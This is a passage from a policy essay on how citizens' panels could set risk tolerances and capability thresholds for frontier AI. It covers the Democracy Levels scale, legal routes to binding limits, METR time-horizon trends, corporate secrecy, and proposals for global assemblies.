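A panel's recommendations can have several degrees of force between being ignored and being obeyed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades these on a scale called the Democracy Levels, modelled partly on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. The scale measures how much power over a decision has moved from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator, to a democratic process. The paper's examples concern rules on persuasion by AI, and the table applies the levels to capability thresholds.

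| Level | Who decides | What it might mean for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority alone | A company's board chooses its own threshold |
| 1 | The authority, after hearing from the process | A panel suggests a risk tolerance and the company interprets it |
| 2 | The process, unless the authority uses a veto or amendment procedure fixed in advance | The panel's tolerance takes effect unless a regulator vetoes it on stated grounds |
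| 3 | The process, with no veto if the result is feasible and within its remit | A regulator must apply the panel's tolerance |
| 4 | As at Level 3, and a condition fixed in advance starts the process automatically | A new panel meets whenever a developer plans a much more capable model |
| 5 | A system of democratic bodies that also decides when and how to use such processes | The public's institutions control the whole procedure for setting limits |

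The Danish conferences, the South Australian jury and a recent European panel were all at Level 1. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, the European panel's roughly 150 randomly selected citizens discussed AI among other topics and gave the Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026. The Commission welcomed them without saying which it would adopt. The Korean panel was at Level 3 in practice, but at Level 1 in law because the government could have broken its promise.

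An organization can make different decisions at different levels. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of an AI company that decides whether to release models at Level 2 and how its models should behave at Level 4. A binding result can also expire after a set period, such as two years, or once a model passes a certain benchmark. That would suit a risk tolerance, which a company or regulator needs to rely on for a while but should not have to keep forever.

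A higher level is not always better, because Level 3 commits everyone to a bad decision if the panel is poorly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess the quality of the process and public trust in it. They also ask whether the authority can commit itself publicly, fit the process into its normal work and bind itself by technical or legal means. A company may find it difficult to bind itself, because its board can usually repeal its own resolutions.

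Up to Level 3 on the scale, the authority still decides when to consult people and what to ask them. A company could reach Level 3 by letting a panel make a binding decision about how much detail to publish on its tests, while still deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable. Judging a company therefore requires looking at which decisions it has handed over as well as its level.

### Three legal routes to a binding AI threshold

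The most secure route is for a legislature to write the limit into law. A panel could recommend a risk tolerance, a parliamentary committee could examine it, and elected members could vote on it, much as Irish legislators did with the abortion limit. This largely meets Lafont's objection, because voters can punish the people who made the decision. It also raises few legal problems over delegation, since the legislature uses its own power.

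The main obstacle is that the legislature can ignore the panel or weaken its limit, as the French one did. Legislating is also slow. Ireland took about 20 months to go from its assembly's vote to an Act, and a detailed AI threshold could be out of date by then. A legislature could reduce this problem by putting only the risk tolerance in the law and having a regulator derive capability thresholds from it. When the US Congress delegates rule-making to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A stated limit on risk would be a clearer instruction than an order to prevent "unreasonable" harm.

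The next route is a law that requires a regulator to consult a panel and answer it in public before setting or changing a threshold. Similar requirements already exist. Since 2011, French law has required a public debate that includes citizens' conferences before any reform of the rules on bioethics. In German-speaking Belgium, parliament must discuss the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and explain any it rejects. Chwalisz recommends making panels compulsory by law under certain conditions, such as before long-term projects above a certain cost. The OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021) describes models for making such arrangements permanent.

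A duty to consult a panel does little unless the regulator has the power to set thresholds, and current laws in the EU, California and New York leave the thresholds to companies. Even with that power, the regulator could publish a bland response and carry on as before. A law could make this harder by requiring the regulator to state the tolerance it chose, how far this differs from the panel's, and why. Courts could then check whether it gave proper reasons, even if they would not judge whether those reasons were right.

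The law also limits how far a regulator can defer to a panel. British public bodies may not "fetter their discretion", which means they must keep an open mind and cannot promise in advance to do whatever someone else decides. American agencies must justify their rules with evidence and respond to significant public comments, so a court could strike down a threshold whose only justification was that a panel wanted it. US federal advisory committees may only advise, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise.

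Handing the decision to the panel would be even riskier. American courts have long been suspicious of laws that give regulatory power to private people. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private body helps to calculate the charges, because the federal regulator keeps the final say. In the EU, the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 prevents institutions from giving wide discretionary powers to outside bodies, though later cases have relaxed this somewhat for EU agencies. Choosing how much risk a society will accept involves very wide discretion. An American or EU regulator would therefore be safer treating the panel's answer as evidence and adopting a risk tolerance in its own name, which puts the panel at Level 1 or perhaps Level 2.

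The remaining route is to write the panel's risk tolerance into a technical standard or the conditions of a licence. A standard could require developers to show that a model adds less risk than the figure the panel recommended, while engineers would still decide how to show it. A regulator could make the same figure a condition of a licence to train or release a frontier model, and suspend the licence of a company that exceeded it.

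None of the three AI laws requires such a licence, so a legislature would have to create one first. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Companies can also afford to send more experts to standards committees than most public-interest groups can, which gives them many chances to weaken the figure. A law that automatically adopted each new panel's decision would raise the delegation problem again. The law could instead name one panel's result and require an official decision before a later result replaces it. Cambridge's 1993 ordinance, by contrast, accepted changes to the federal guidelines by default.

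An AI company could use a version of this route without any new law. It could commission an independent panel and write the resulting tolerance into its safety framework. California could then penalise the company for exceeding that limit. However, the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies California's law fully covers, and a company could change the limit in its framework as long as it published its reasons.

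## How could a lay panel work with fast-moving and partly secret AI evidence?

AI models can improve a lot between a panel's first and last meetings, and companies keep some of the best evidence about these models confidential. Both problems mainly affect choosing tests and judging results, so most workable designs give those tasks to other people and ask the panel how much risk to accept.

### How much AI changes during an assembly

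METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. The table shows this growth over the length of the average panels in the OECD's data and over the time Ireland took to turn its assembly's vote on abortion into an Act.

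| Process | Duration | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 2 weeks | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Citizens' jury | 5 weeks | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Citizens' assembly | 47 weeks | 3.0 | 8 times |
| From the Irish vote to the Act | 20 months | 5.6 | 47 times |

These durations exclude the months organisers spend recruiting members and preparing the briefing. Keeping up used to be less of a problem for assemblies. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so it would have grown about threefold during an average assembly.

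Suppose an assembly first meets when the best models have a horizon of 27 hours, about the level public models had reached by November 2026. It chooses a threshold of 100 hours on METR's test, expecting that to leave plenty of room. If the trend continues, models will pass 100 hours after about seven months, four months before the assembly's last meeting. To stay ahead of models for two years after that meeting, the threshold would have to be about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. Nobody could time people on tasks that long. Even in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

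The test also changes. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by the time of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), frontier models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. A law that named one version of the test would therefore end up relying on a version METR had stopped using. The measured trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are included, and the results are imprecise. For the model Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the margin of error was 2.3 times METR's central estimate, a gap equal to more than four months of progress.

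An assembly could try to anticipate AI progress, but specialists have trouble doing that. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made predictions about AI progress in 2026. With about ten months of the year left, her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Supporters of panels see some value in slowness. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may slow decisions down just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This is a fair point about a decision that can wait, but deliberation slows a company down only if the company has to wait for the panel's answer.

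A panel's risk tolerance stays current longer than a model's test scores. If a panel accepts an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a particular disaster, that limit still applies when a better model comes out. Experts may need to reassess which models fall within the limit, but they can do that without reconvening the panel. Members might still want to revise the limit if AI turned out to be more useful than they had expected.

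### What companies keep secret

Companies withhold evidence that could help attackers or competitors. The most informative recent case involves METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had deep access, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

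METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing but could not check whether METR had weighed it well. Seeing the secret evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

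The same case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's definition that the company had probably crossed it already. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. A lay panel asked to settle the disagreement would have had no more evidence than she did and much less experience interpreting it.

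A panel that sets a risk tolerance needs far less information. Members need to know how likely an attack is, how many people it might kill, how much a model raises its chance of success, and what society would lose without the model. Evaluators can usually say that a model doubled novices' success at one stage without saying which stage or what advice the model gave. METR's staff have also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM has so far concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Such reporting lets outsiders judge how carefully a company tested its model without seeing anything an attacker could use.

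Some evidence is harder to separate. The estimate of how many attacks to expect may come from intelligence agencies, and if the panel saw only a vague range, it would have little idea what its tolerance meant. Someone also has to check that the public summary does not misrepresent the evidence.

### A global assembly as a witness

The most ambitious proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), would use an assembly to help rival companies and countries slow down together. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. The paper starts from the problem that the leaders of AI companies say they want a slower pace, but each fears that the others would race ahead. The American and Chinese governments are in the same position, and their race gives American companies their main argument against binding regulation.

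Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can catch a hare alone, but then the stag escapes. They would all prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when they stop trusting the others to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

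An example with invented payoffs shows why this matters. Suppose each of two countries values a shared slowdown at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. Raising each country's confidence that the other will slow down from 50% to 80% would therefore stop the race without threats. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better at every value of *p*, so reassurance would not help.

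Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Independent evaluators can begin to provide verification. But they will not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the company being evaluated engages them and sets the thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

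An independent assembly could be more credible than an evaluator chosen by a company, but it cannot detect cheating by itself. If a country raced in secret for six months before anyone told the assembly, its models' time horizons could roughly triple. Inspectors would have to watch continuously, and the assembly would have to rely on their reports. Secrecy is the biggest problem in a global assembly, because each government would have to show evidence about its best models to citizens of rival states. The assembly would be better suited to choosing the limits the inspectors enforce and deciding whether the inspectors are independent enough.

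A slower pace need not apply to all AI. In a Japanese television interview, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let tools known to be safe, such as translation, keep accelerating, and would move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands well. An assembly could draw this distinction without seeing secret evidence, although experts would have to say which systems belong in which group.

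### Three tiers at different speeds

In the essay published a month earlier, Landemore tried to solve the problem of speed. If there were a few years to spare, she would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, followed by a global assembly and ideally local referendums. She had called for something like this in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Because there may not be enough time, she now proposes starting with a faster process and replacing it as better results arrive.

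| Tier | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | AI models ask people around the world what AI should do and never do | A draft within months |
| Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators | Arguments that people have tested on each other |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies feed into a global one, which can ratify, amend or replace the draft | Broader participation and public authority |

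The consultation would run on the companies' own chatbots, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly users of ChatGPT in June 2026. Landemore would also publish the results by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy, for example, did not hide an African or Indian emphasis on development. She accepts that respondents might not be representative, that AI summaries could be skewed, and that a few companies would control the models that wrote them. She argues that many constitutions people now accept began with worse exclusions, such as excluding women, which later generations corrected.

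Online deliberation has been done on a large scale before. Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Tang describes a smaller exercise in Taiwan in 2024 on fraudulent online adverts, many of which used deepfakes. The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask for ideas, then chose 447 people to match the population and put them at tables of ten. AI only facilitated the discussion. An idea went forward only if its proposer could persuade the other nine people at the table.

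A three-month consultation would finish before the time horizon doubled, so the proposal does well on speed. It also avoids the secrecy problem by asking only about things people can judge without secret evidence. But this limits what it could contribute to a threshold. People in Taiwan had seen the fraudulent adverts for themselves, whereas hardly anyone has seen a model help to design a pathogen. Most people would agree that AI should never help anyone make a biological weapon, but that doesn't settle how sure a company must be that its model won't. A later tier could ask people how much risk they would tolerate, but they would need the kind of briefing that a chatbot consultation leaves out.

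In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Landemore argued that elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not be the only ones to decide AI's purpose and limits. Her three-tier proposal still depends on the companies for the quickest results. She would have the United Nations convene the final assembly, partly so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they started.

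### Dividing the work by type of decision

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes a smaller role for assemblies. They would choose values and acceptable risks in advance, help set limits on emergency powers, and later review whether officials and companies acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose incidents, because an assembly is too slow, lacks the knowledge and might spread dangerous information.

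In an emergency, officials have to act before anyone can deliberate, but people may reasonably object if officials can do whatever they like. An assembly could agree beforehand on what officials may do. For example, it might let a regulator stop a company from using a new model for 14 days on suspicion alone, require stronger evidence for an extension, and require a public explanation within three months. Rules like these would have applied as soon as OpenAI suspected that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, even if the assembly had last met a year before.

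This division works well for fast-moving evidence but only partly for secret evidence. An assembly can choose values using public evidence, but redactions like those in METR's report will limit any review of whether a company judged its model correctly. The assembly could still ask whether the company followed its own procedure, told the regulator on time and gave evaluators the access it had promised.

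The Citizens' Track, a campaign for public participation in AI governance, focuses more on getting international bodies to listen. Davies calls for "docking points", places in the official process where leaders commit to hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberations. Funders would support community assemblies on AI and the organisations that connect them to global meetings, while practitioners would produce shared briefing material. The obvious docking points are the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. In September 2026 the campaign, with the British campaign group Connected by Data as its secretariat, held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

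Assemblies that meet continuously in many places could have answers ready when a summit begins, so the Citizens' Track loses less time than a process that starts from nothing. But time horizons grow about tenfold a year at the current rate, so an annual summit would be a poor place to react to a new capability. Community assemblies also could never see confidential evidence. They are better suited to finding harms that specialists have missed and showing where countries disagree about red lines. Leaders who have promised only to engage with the results can reject them.

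A permanent body could act between summits. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed at its launch in September 2024. It began with climate change, and the plan was to start on AI in early 2026. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests panels that can reconvene quickly and juries that work in parallel. Parallel juries would save time only on questions that organisers can separate, such as how much risk to accept from biological weapons and how much from cyberattacks.

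### One possible procedure

A country could combine several of these ideas. The group sizes and deadlines below are only illustrative.

| Task | Who does it | Time allowed | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk tolerance and red lines | Standing panel of 60 | 10 weeks | Public |
| Turn them into thresholds and tests | Independent experts | 4 weeks | Public and confidential |
| Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | Evaluators and the regulator | Days | Public and confidential |
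| Check what the public cannot see | 8 vetted panel members | 2 weeks | Confidential |
| Review how everyone handled a breach | Standing panel | 6 weeks | Public, plus the vetted members' report |
| Renew or change the tolerance | Standing panel with some new members | Once a year | Public |

The panel first decides how much added risk it will accept from each hazard, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It also decides how much worse it is to miss a danger than to restrict a safe model, and which model abilities it would never accept.

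Experts turn these answers into tests and show the panel what the tests mean in practice. They might explain that a company could release a model that helps a novice with two stages of an attack but not three. Members can reconsider their answers if this surprises them. Experts may later replace a test that has become too easy, but they must first run both tests on the same models. If the new test passes a model that the old one would have flagged, the vetted members must approve the new test. Stricter tests take effect immediately.

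The experts also need to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, because models improve while companies test them and prepare safeguards. Suppose ability doubles every 3.6 months, evaluators test every two months, and a company needs three months to install safeguards. Ability could grow by a factor of 2^(5/3.6), or about 2.6, before the safeguards are ready. If the true ability might also be 2.3 times the measured one, as with Claude Opus 4.5, the trigger should be at about one sixth of the dangerous level. Help with biological weapons may not improve at the same rate as software skills, so experts would need to estimate the rate for each hazard.

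The organisers draw the eight vetted members by lottery from panel members who volunteer and pass a security check. The eight read the confidential evidence in a secure room with their own technical adviser. They don't tell the rest of the panel what they read, but they answer set questions about whether the public summary is fair, whether the evidence it leaves out made them more or less worried, and whether the stated reasons for secrecy seem genuine. METR's right to disclose how far its findings depended on redacted evidence is a good model. Jurors in some American trials already see classified evidence without needing a security clearance.

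When a model crosses a threshold, the regulator and the company act within the limits the panel set in advance. The panel reviews the case afterwards and recommends changes. Once a year it renews the tolerance, after a third of its members have been replaced. If the panel fails to meet, the existing tolerance stays in force, so nobody can loosen a limit by cancelling the panel's budget.

### Where the procedure could fail

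The group that sees the secret evidence will not represent the public as well as the full panel does. Security checks tend to exclude people with debts, criminal records or close ties abroad. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of volunteers, and 40% of its members fail the check, compared with 10% of other volunteers. The minority would then make up only 14% of those who pass, and the chance that a group of eight includes none of its members would rise from about 17% to 29%. A larger group would represent the public better but would be more likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with eight members and 45% with 60.

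The vetted members may also come to depend on the people who brief them. They can't discuss what they have read with friends, journalists or outside critics, so they have few ways to discover that an explanation was misleading. Tang insists in the Japanese interview that every check on AI must be thoroughly open, transparent and verifiable, and a secure room does not meet that standard. It would help to publish a list of what the company withheld, as METR did, and to give the vetted members the right to say publicly that they were not satisfied.

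Too many alarms could overwhelm the panel. If five companies each test for three hazards every two months, they will produce 90 results a year. Even if every model were safe, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four or five false alarms, and spending six weeks reviewing each one would take about half the year. The panel would have to limit itself to the most serious cases, or those where the company and the regulator disagreed.

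A more basic weakness is that the procedure relies on companies to hand over the evidence. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and kept the right to redact its report. A regulator would need legal power to demand the documents, and the vetted members would need a guarantee that the company could not edit their answers.

### Would competing states take any notice?

The Trump administration has given little sign that it would accept an assembly's limit on AI. Hendrix quotes President Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026: "whoever wins AI, wins". Under the payoffs described earlier, this suggests that he values winning the race more than a shared slowdown. If so, a credible witness would make no difference. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how Trump threatened AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory powers if they tried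 to slow down. Even a company that wanted to follow a panel could therefore be punished for doing so.

Landemore replies that a global agreement could matter without being enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable supplies of chips or computing power. She admits that many of the Declaration's signatories violate it daily. A norm that takes decades to gain influence would also be slow to address a technology that changes in months. The United States has less to fear from exclusion than most countries because its companies control so much of the computing power.

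In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) prefers the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies changed their refrigerants once they all faced the same deadline. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, giving those countries a reason to join. The case is encouraging, but the chemicals had substitutes and fewer military uses than AI, and inspectors could identify them more easily than they can measure a model's abilities.

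A national panel could partly address competition from rivals by choosing two risk tolerances, one for when rivals are also limiting their models and a looser one for when they are not. Anthropic's policy already distinguishes between what the company will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. With two tolerances, the public rather than a company's board would decide how much extra danger competition can justify. The regulator would still have to verify whether rivals were limiting their models. Governments may also find a panel harder to ignore if the public agrees with it, and Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

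### Could a panel lend legitimacy to the experts' choice?

A panel could also provide cover for a limit that experts or companies chose. Members might spend ten weeks on a risk tolerance while the experts' assumptions determined the threshold. A company could then describe the result as the public's choice. This is a particular danger with industry bodies. According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They modelled it on an organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, but unlike that organisation, it has no government agency supervising it. A lay panel attached to such a body could make it look more accountable than it is.

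The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. With 20 attempted attacks a year, a tolerance ten times stricter moved the threshold from help with three stages to help with one. If experts assume 200 attempts, both tolerances put the threshold at one stage, so the panel's choice between them makes no difference.

To check whether the panel affected the threshold, experts could publish the threshold that follows from the panel's tolerance alongside those for tolerances ten times stricter and ten times looser. If all three are the same, the company should not claim that the public set the threshold. If they differ, people can see how much difference the panel made. Ovadya and colleagues' scale would then help show whether the panel had real authority over the decision or only gave advice.

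The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the interest in sortition and deliberation more broadly, arguing that researchers should pay more attention to enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A one-off panel disbands after its last meeting, while unions, campaign groups and political parties can keep up pressure for years. This criticism applies less to a standing panel that reviews breaches, but even that panel would need organised groups outside it to notice when a regulator ignored its advice. The panel could help them by publishing its tolerance, its reasons and any minority report in language that people who never attended can use.
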